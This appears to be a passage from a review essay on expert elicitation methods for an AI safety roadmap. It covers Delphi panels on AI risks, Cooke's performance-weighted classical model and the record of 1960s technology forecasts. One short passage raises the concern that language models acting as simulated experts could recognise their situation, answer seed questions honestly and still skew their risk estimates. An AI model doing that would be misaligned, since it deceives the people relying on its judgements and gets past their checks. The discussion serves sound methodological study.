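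The type of feedback may explain some of the variation. Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in which some people estimated again with no feedback, others saw the averages, and a third group saw only other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their answers least often, but their accuracy improved most. People who saw averages changed their answers more, mostly not towards the truth. But Dalkey's team found no benefit from adding reasons to the medians, perhaps because students guessing at telephone numbers had few good reasons to share. In other experiments, groups that answered again without feedback did as well as Delphi panels or better, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the question.

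Two of the findings that Rowe and Wright review are discouraging for a feasibility roadmap. One team found that rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would, and a feasibility assumption is usually a claim about whether something will work at all. Another team found that panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it, but it is not obvious which field covers a safety method that nobody has built. Most of the evidence also comes from students answering simplified questionnaires, so specialists with strong opinions could do better or worse.

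### 272 experts on 24 risks from AI

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi panel to compare 24 risks from AI, including discrimination, fraud, unemployment, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

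The team contacted 826 people directly or on the recommendation of colleagues, and 163 of them (20%) took part. The other 109 panellists (40% of the panel) came through a public self-nomination form or outreach in professional networks, channels for which nobody can calculate a response rate. Only nine panellists worked at companies building the most advanced AI.

Members answered online questionnaires in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers, the anonymous comments, and summaries of the comments, at least some of which an AI had written. When they returned, the form already contained their earlier answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the member had reconsidered it. In all, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

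Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Rowe and Wright are wary of such self-assessments because some studies found no connection between how expert people think they are and how well they estimate.

For each risk, a panellist spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each level was within five years. The scale described ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy and to democracy. Deaths and money show how wide the levels are:

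| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Panellists did this for each of two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no additional measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that organisations and governments would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

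The team ranked the risks by turning each spread of points into a weighted average of the severity levels, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, the five levels get 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points, in that order, which gives 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. Under business as usual, the top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. They were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

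The probabilities of catastrophe drew more attention than the scores. Under business as usual, the average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. It stayed at 5% or more for all 24.

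None of these figures is a consensus. Saeri and colleagues applied their consensus rule only to other questions, about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. The rule required at least 90% of answers on a five-point scale to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% to lie exactly on it. (A supplement to the paper gives the second figure as 50%, which could change the result in close cases.) Panellists agreed far more often about extremes. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the rule, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". For the probabilities, Saeri and colleagues report averages and say that experts disagreed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

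### How much of the 5% comes from the scale

It is odd that risks as different as toxic content and AI-assisted weapons should all have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even after sensible precautions. Partition dependence could explain it, since 5% is exactly what someone who thinks the worst of five levels impossible reports when the pull towards an even split is 0.25. Nobody has measured the pull in this panel, but applying that illustrative value to its averages shows what would change:

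| Risk | Reported, business as usual | Reported, with mitigations | Corrected, business as usual | Corrected, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 22% | 9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 21% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 17% | 8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 15% | 3% |
| Any risk reported at 5% | | 5% | | 0% |

The most serious risks hardly change under business as usual. The floor disappears, as do the five risks that stayed above 10% after mitigation, as far as the table covers them.

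Some of the panel's averages fell by as much as 10 percentage points between the scenarios, which would not happen if the scale alone produced the answers. The scale could still have shifted the answers, because its five levels would add the same amount to both scenarios. The fall is therefore sounder evidence than the average in either scenario.

The written reasons are stronger evidence. One panellist gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm and a 30% chance of severe harm under business as usual, which leaves nothing for catastrophe. Another wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years but kept a small probability because technology was advancing quickly. So at least some panellists chose their zeros or small numbers deliberately. If many gave zero, a minority with high answers must have produced the average, just as nine people at 0%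 and one at 50% average 5%. The study's data are public, so a reader can check how many panellists gave each answer.

The definition of catastrophe could also explain part of the floor, even if panellists were unbiased. One panellist wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from biased AI under $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would reach the $100 billion threshold for the top level if losses are added together. The organisers had raised this threshold from $10 billion because testers pointed out that some risks exceed that sum every year. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", so anyone who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose one or the other. A 5% estimate therefore does not always refer to an event that kills a million people.

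The lowest figures most likely reflect a mixture of the scale, the broad definition and a few very worried people. A roadmap should not treat 5% as the remaining danger from a minor risk, or add the 24 figures together. If the risks were independent, a 5% chance of each of the 24 would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. But they overlap, since an AI system that helped someone build a bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the combined chance.

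### The caveats on calibration and self-selection

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They chose specialists because few forecasters know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they accept that specialists may be less well calibrated. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but they were judging an event with about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates on forecasting platforms agree with the panel's within a factor of ten, which is loose agreement, since a factor of ten separates a 5% risk from a 0.5% risk.

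They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and may worry most about the risks they study. One question allows a partial check, because all panellists chose their top three concerns from the full list. Concentration of power, and weapons and cyberattacks, came near the top both as concerns and by severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth among concerns but twentieth by severity, which only panellists who claimed expertise in it judged, so for that risk, at least, the specialists did not seem more worried than the rest. But everyone on the panel had chosen to take part in a study of AI risk, so this check can't show how they compare with experts who had not.

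Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts whether any particular measure would work, which is the most important limit for a roadmap. They kept the mitigation scenario short on purpose and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities is therefore not an estimate of what evaluations, security or regulation would achieve. It could reflect confidence in some measure, or only that a high number has more room to fall. They recommend a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable mitigations are.

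### Panels on AI safety measures

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a three-round online Delphi panel for RAND in January and February 2025, reported in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. Twenty-four US experts judged the desirability and feasibility of 11 kinds of legal and policy measures that might push AI developers to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

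The panel was not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the end it had grown more sceptical that most were feasible. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. It ranked mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. Panellists thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the next five to ten years.

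The panellists' shift towards scepticism runs against the optimism one might expect from people discussing their own field's proposals. Good objections may have persuaded them, or they may have simply moved towards a sceptical majority. A reader needs the comments from panellists who changed their minds to tell which happened.

Feasibility here is largely political, and a measure can be hard to enact and still work well. A roadmap that reported the result as "experts think mandatory audits are ineffective" would present a forecast of what legislators will do as a finding about how well audits work. Voluntary standards are easy to adopt, but that is no evidence that companies would follow them. An organiser could avoid the confusion by asking separately for the chance that a government adopts the measure by a given year and how far it would reduce the risk if adopted.

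Saeri and colleagues' panel assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governance bodies, while the RAND panel ranked the most forceful government measures last. These results are compatible because the first panel was judging who ought to act and the RAND panel was judging which measures were promising. The two studies are not fully separate, since Elie Alhajjar co-wrote both. The larger study, by Saeri and colleagues, has 188 authors, many of whom served on its panel.

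*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a variant designed to expose disagreement instead of reducing it. In mid-2024, 29 European AI experts rated statements about AI governance for feasibility, desirability, importance and agreement, and explained their answers. The researchers used the first of two rounds to find the issues on which the experts disagreed most, such as gaps in the EU's rules and the role of citizens. They caution that few people from industry took part, which matters most for questions about what companies could feasibly do.

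The group of academics in AI governance, law and ethics shrank from eight to six between the rounds. Losses like this can shift a group's average rating even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose eight people rate a measure's feasibility at 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, an average of 3. If two of those who said 2 leave, the average rises to 3.3. Organisers can avoid mistaking this for a change of opinion by comparing rounds only among people who answered both, and by reporting the first answers of those who left. The larger study has the same problem, since 58 of its 272 participants did not complete all three rounds.

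None of these panels estimated the chance that a technical safety method, such as interpretability or using one AI system to supervise another, would work.

### Using a Delphi result in a roadmap

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) states that a Delphi study can support a claim about expert consensus but nothing stronger. According to the review, the most common mistake in Delphi studies is presenting consensus as proof that something is effective. Its model example is a study in which 20 security practitioners spent three rounds choosing defences against attackers who trick employees. The study could show which defences practitioners favour, but not which ones stop attacks.

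A consensus can still be a good reason to put a capability early in the roadmap, if specialists from several fields agree, after reading one another's objections, that a method cannot work without it. The panel is also an easy way to collect objections that one author would miss. For a date or a probability, the author should print the first-round spread next to the final one and say how many members crossed the median, and why. The review also recommends reporting the definition of an expert, the number who dropped out, a stopping rule fixed in advance, and the statistic used to decide consensus.

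Averages also lose the conditions that experts attach to their judgements. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists this loss of conditional detail among the weaknesses of consensus methods. "Feasible if developers share access to their models" and "feasible if computing gets ten times cheaper" can both become a 4 out of 5. A roadmap needs the conditions more than the score because they are what has to happen first.

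Where a panel stays divided, the roadmap's author should find out what kind of disagreement it is. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most disputes about who is exposed to a risk, while disputes about who should be responsible depend largely on values. A roadmap can include experiments to address disputes about exposure, but disputes about responsibility need a political decision. For disagreements that remain after three rounds, Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which the opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds.

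## Elicitation that scores the experts

Delphi panels usually count every member's final answer equally, whatever that member's record on similar questions. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative that he called the classical model. The organisers mix the questions they need answered with seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn. They then use performance weighting, which gives experts influence on the pooled answer according to their scores on the seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, food-borne disease, ice sheets and a long volcanic eruption on Montserrat among the model's uses.

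### How the score works

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% points. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the truth should fall in the two outer intervals 5% of the time each, and in the two inner ones 45% of the time each. The organisers count where the true answers to the seed questions fell and measure the gap between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p*:

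*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds nothing. The result is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. With *M* seed questions, 2*M* × *I* roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert's probabilities are right. The calibration score is the chance of drawing a value at least this large from that distribution, which is how often a calibrated expert would look at least this bad through bad luck.

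Suppose there are ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in an expert's four intervals. Then *I* = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094, or about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and the score is 0.83. An expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has an *I* of 0.751. Multiplying by 20 gives 15.0, and the score is about 0.002.

| Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point | Calibration score |
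|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

The best possible score on ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a question in each outer interval. The expert in the last row gave ranges that always contained the truth, but the truth was always below the median. If the questions were about dates, this expert always expected things to happen later than they did, which a simple count of hits would not show.

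Informativeness is the other half of the score. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that covers everybody's answers and the truth, widen it by 10%, and treat an even spread over it as the answer of someone who knows nothing. They use the same formula to measure how far the expert's answer departs from that even spread. If the widened range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The organisers average these scores over the questions.

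An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. If both experts typically give ranges like these, the cautious expert (20, 50, 80) with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 has a product of 0.19, and the confident expert (40, 50, 60) with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has a product of 0.002. The cautious expert then gets 99% of the weight. With counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, the confident expert's product would be 0.12 and the cautious expert's share would fall to 62%, so narrow ranges can partly make up for two extra misses but not for four.

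Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off is also meant to ensure that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe.

Finally, the organisers average the experts' whole distributions rather than their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues give an example with two experts, whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert considers likely. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200, with or without performance weights.

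### Does scoring improve the answer?

Cooke and Louis Goossens published results from the first 45 panels in 2008. Performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, they measured success with the classical model's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage.

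Critics therefore tested the weights on questions held back from the scoring. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the missing question. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng did the same with more panels. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 panels, but no significant difference after extending the analysis to 40.

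Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the removed tail. The objection is sound, though the coin example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model.

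Justin Eggstaff and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every possible way of dividing the seed questions into a set for finding the weights and a set for testing them. Colson and Cooke used the same code, but kept only the divisions that used 80% of the questions to find the weights, because weights from fewer questions were unstable. They analysed 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 panels.

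| Study | Panels | Questions held back | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | 45 | None | 44 |
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 |
| Lin and Cheng | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible division | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20% | 42 |

Many panels appear in more than one row. If the two kinds of weighting were equally good, chance would produce 26 or more wins out of 33 about one time in a thousand. The typical ratio between the two scores was 1.44 in the 33 panels and 1.63 in the 49, where a ratio above 1 favours performance weights. In the 33 panels it ranged from 0.44 to 7.5. Cooke invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but the data are public.

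The improvement came from narrower ranges. In the 49 panels, the average calibration score on held-back questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54), but the gain in informativeness more than made up for it. Cooke and colleagues say that doubling the informativeness roughly halves the width of the 90% range. This helps a planner who has to choose a date, but one who mainly fears being confidently wrong has less reason to prefer performance weights.

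The gain is also smaller for single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those of the equally weighted one. These figures imply that scoring the experts reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Asking for ranges and combining whole distributions with equal weights, which requires no seed questions, reduced the error by about 32% compared with averaging medians. Cooke and colleagues do not mention holding back any questions for this comparison, so even the 12% may overstate the gain.

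The best argument for scoring experts is how much they differ. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the stated probabilities of about three quarters of the 530 experts in these panels. To check whether the differences were just luck, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members 1,000 times and compared the scrambled panels with the real one. By luck alone, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the scrambled ones in two or three of the 49 panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the experts may be interchangeable in about a fifth of panels.

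That is good evidence that skill carries over from one seed question to the next. The weights are less reliable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The analysts recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them received no weight in some sets and all of it in others. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, the most commonly used version of the weights produced the same result as the single best expert. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

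The test also treats the seed questions as independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for cases where they are not. If ten questions contained only as much independent information as five, halving the test statistic would raise the score of the expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 from 0.002 to 0.06. Questions about AI are especially likely to be dependent, since ten questions about next year's test scores may all depend on how good the next generation of models is.

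### Two protocols built around discussion

In the classical model, experts can answer without ever speaking to each other. The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that adds a conversation. Its name gives the steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence in that range, the format that the ransomware study used.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's answers and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator. They try to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree.
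3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, with equal weights or, if they asked seed questions, with performance weights.

Because the experts choose their own level of confidence, the organisers have to convert the ranges to the same level. One common way is to stretch each range outwards from the best guess, in proportion to the increase in confidence. If an expert's best guess is 30 and they are 60% confident that the answer lies between 20 and 50, the 90% range becomes 15 to 60.

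In the Sheffield method, known as SHELF, experts first write down their own judgements, and a facilitator then leads a discussion of the differences. The group finally agrees on one distribution, which is meant to describe what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can therefore accept the result without giving up their own opinions. However, persuasive people can influence it, which is one of the problems that the Delphi method's anonymity was meant to solve.

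The choice of method depends on the question and the time available. The classical model suits measurable quantities with many related quantities whose values are known, such as contamination rates. It is also useful when someone will later ask why one expert's judgement counted more than another's. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes some evidence that equal weights do about as well as performance-based weights, or only slightly worse, so an organiser with no good seed questions may lose little by weighting experts equally. IDEA works well for a scattered panel and for questions that people are likely to read differently. The Sheffield method is better for a few people who each know a different part of the problem and need to settle one or two crucial quantities, but it would take far too long for fifty.

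### From AI test scores to estimates of harm

Developers can measure what an AI system does on a test, but regulators want to know how much harm it could cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says a direct mapping from test results to potential harm would be desirable, and uses expert elicitation as an intermediate step. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol.

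Experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at one technical step of an attack on a large company if it had the help of an AI system. They made an estimate for each of five security puzzles, assuming that puzzle was the hardest the system could reliably solve. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% for a group without AI. The experts' average estimate was 30–35% for the AI systems of early 2025 and 40–65% for a system that could solve the hardest puzzles.

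The panel was tiny. Of 20 specialists invited, 11 accepted and nine took part for at least the first hour. Two then left, and the organisers excluded two others who turned out to have misread the question. For the third and fourth puzzles, the published answers come from five people, three in one discussion group and two in the other. Their answers for the fourth puzzle show what discussion did:

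| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The members of each group moved closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable AI system would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are much tidier than real operations and are weak evidence about them. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have reported about 58% or about 33%, and the experts would have seemed to agree either way. Murray and colleagues deserve credit for publishing every answer, which lets readers see the split between the groups.

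The elicitation included no seed questions, so nobody can tell which group had better judgement. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, which may have biased the estimates, as some participants said they felt drawn to raise their estimate each time.

In the later ransomware study, by some of the same researchers, the nine specialists gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. One specialist gave an estimate one third of the starting figure without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

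Murray and colleagues did not score the specialists in this study either. They checked whether specialists gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as someone who takes disagreement seriously might. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across specialists, with a mean of 0.38. This check is a poor substitute for seed questions, because a specialist who is right when everyone else is wrong, and knows it, would look overconfident. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine could be far from the truth.

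Organisers may skip seed questions partly to save time, since the specialists' work took weeks or months. But each specialist had to make 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers per round, and ten seed questions would have added 30 numbers, once. Finding good questions would have been the harder part.

### Scoring simulated experts

The nine specialists estimated only one of the study's nine risk models. For the others, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, which were copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as people with different backgrounds. On the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, so such gaps compound. If three quantities were each 50% lower, the total would be one eighth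 as large. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts'.

In two of the models without human estimates, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would reduce the expected harm, partly because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the starting figures. For a quantity with a long tail of high values, cutting off the tail lowers the mean. The classical model would give more weight to such ranges for being informative, but only if the seed questions showed that the experts were also calibrated.

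Simulated experts are much easier to score than human ones because they can answer hundreds of seed questions in an afternoon. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's classical model to a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the weighted panel got 85.85% right, behind a rival weighting scheme's 86.52%. With fifty, it got 87.42%, ahead of the rival's 86.78%. Unlike exam questions, a roadmap's questions don't have known answers.

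*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a simulated Delphi panel for safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. The panel's designers first tested it on 100 forecasting questions from Metaculus with known answers. They gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds. This rewards consistency rather than accuracy, so an expert that gave the same wrong answer every time would get the most weight. Questions about past events also need care, because a language model's training data may include the answers.

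*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises the concern that a simulated expert is the same kind of system as the one whose risk it is estimating. More capable models might recognise this and bias their answers. Seed questions would not necessarily reveal the bias, because a model could answer those harmless questions honestly and still skew its risk estimates.

### Seed questions for something nobody has built

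The main difficulty for feasibility roadmaps is finding seed questions that resemble the target. If the target question is about food contamination, a good seed question is about another contamination rate. It is harder to find one that resembles the question of whether researchers will ever be able to read a deceptive plan from inside an AI system, because any question that can be answered this year is about something researchers can already do or measure.

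The questions also differ in form. In the classical model, experts give 5%, 50% and 95% points for each quantity. An expert who thinks a method has a 30% chance of never working cannot give a 95% point for its arrival date. Organisers can partly solve this by asking about groups of methods, for example how many of 20 named methods will have passed a given test by 2030. Experts can give all three points for that number, but their answers don't show which methods will work.

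Expert elicitation on ice sheets is the best precedent for long-range use, because sea-level rise over the coming decades is also impossible to check now. According to Cooke and colleagues, the team for the 2018 panel spent more time agreeing on the best seed questions than writing them. But glaciologists can already measure the kind of ice that will melt later this century, whereas a safety method for AI systems far beyond current ones may fail for reasons that researchers can't find in any existing system.

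Organisers could score experts on AI questions that will resolve within months, such as the next model's score on a safety test. AI moves fast enough to supply plenty of these. But someone can do well on them by extending a trend or knowing people at the company training the model, and neither would help much in predicting whether a method will hit a fundamental obstacle. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and good short-term scores may not carry over to long-term questions. Organisers could test this by asking one panel about events 6, 18 and 36 months away and checking whether weighting experts by their accuracy on the earliest questions improves the later forecasts. The test would take three years, but the results would be useful for later roadmaps.

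Questions about past progress allow experts to be scored immediately, because the answers already exist. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) reports an elicitation whose seed questions were about past changes in food prices, with answers known only to the analysts. An AI safety version could ask how many of the methods proposed at a 2019 conference still worked when other researchers tried them on larger models. This is much closer to feasibility than next year's test scores are, and it makes the organisers count the failures, which people tend to forget. However, specialists who followed the field closely in 2019 may remember the answers and score well for memory rather than foresight. Obscure questions reduce this problem, and live interviews make it harder to look up answers.

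**Results not yet published.** Cooke and colleagues advise organisers to describe the ideal experiment for each target question, since that often brings to mind similar unpublished experiments. AI companies and government institutes hold many such results. The ideal seed questions for the ransomware study would come from controlled trials comparing people working with and without AI help, because the specialists were estimating that difference. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends comparing the results of such trials with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model. Organisers could first use the same results to score the experts.

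Scoring experts on companies' unpublished results is the strongest reply for harms from existing systems. It requires companies to cooperate, and they may choose which results they share. The organisers would also have to exclude experts who have already seen those results. It helps less with long-range feasibility, because an unpublished result still describes a system that exists.

None of the replies justifies using one set of weights for a whole roadmap, but some parts of a roadmap have good seed questions. For brain emulation, an organiser could easily write ten seed questions about the price of computing or the cost of mapping a neuron. There are hardly any for the level of detail an emulation needs, although changing that level can move the forecast date by decades. It would make sense to use performance weights for computing and scanning and equal weights for the level of detail.

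Performance weights can make an estimate less accurate when the seed questions are unrelated to the target. Suppose 20 experts estimate a date, and each is off by about ten years in a random direction. Their average would be off by only about two years. If unrelated seed questions gave all the weight to one expert, the error would be back to about ten years. Real experts share many of their errors, so the increase in error would be smaller, but the pooled answer would still be one person's opinion. An author who uses performance weights should print the equally weighted answer beside the weighted one, along with the number of experts who received any weight.

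## How past expert forecasts turned out

Seed questions test experts before anyone relies on their forecasts. A slower test is to compare the forecasts with what happened. Researchers have gone back to technology forecasts made since the 1960s and counted how many came true, and since 2021 several groups have asked questions about AI whose answers would be known within a few years.

### Forecasts from the 1960s

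Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) was the first published Delphi study. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war and weapons, each went through four rounds. For each technical event, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert saw an even chance of its happening, and reported the median and quartiles.

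Their summary of the world in 1984 included organ transplants and a worldwide system of relay satellites, but also a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. By 2000 they expected fusion power, a landing on Mars, immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases in general, and a world population of 5.1 billion. The actual population that year was a little over 6 billion.

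Gordon later reviewed the study in a handbook chapter on the Delphi method. He listed 13 forecasts that had been on target, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, and five big misses, which would be a hit rate of 72%. But he called the review cursory. All 13 hits come from the science panel's list of 31 breakthroughs, and Gordon gave no verdict on 15 of the others. For example, he didn't assess the panel's forecast that ocean farming would supply a fifth of the world's food by about 2000. He also didn't check dates, so he counted automated translation as on target without asking whether it had arrived between 1971 and 1975, as the panel expected.

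If a panel's even-chance dates are calibrated, about half of the events should happen by their median dates and about half should happen later or never, so some late events don't show that the panel was too optimistic. Three of the science panel's misses are stronger evidence of excessive optimism. Its median dates were 1986 for fusion power, 1990 for limited weather control and 1994 for general immunisation, and three quarters of the panel gave each of them at least an even chance of happening by 2000.

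The space panel agreed very closely on events due within 15 years, and Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that space specialists expected to keep. The specialists could judge the engineering, but the dates also depended on budgets that governments later cut. A panel on AI safety could agree just as closely because its members all assume the same funding.

In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to look back at their predictions. They judged the forecasts over-optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

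Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were more confident than any of these panels. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight technologists and futurists rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for one that had not happened yet. About 45 of the 100 forecasts averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

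The pass mark was strict. A forecast failed if seven raters gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, because the average was 2.125. It would have passed under a simple majority vote.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that a responsible opinion could be found that each innovation on their main list was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. They gave the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list chances of one in six to five in six. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than that, they must have given each innovation on it more than an 83% chance.

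If Kahn and Wiener put 92.5% on every forecast and 45% came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.075² + 0.55 × 0.925², or 0.47. Lower is better, and putting 50% on every forecast would have scored 0.25. If "very likely" meant about 78%, a more charitable reading, their score is 0.36, which is still worse than 0.25. Muehlhauser cautions that Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict the future, that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody asked other experts about the same 100 innovations at the time, so it is hard to know how difficult the list was.

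### What counts as a hit

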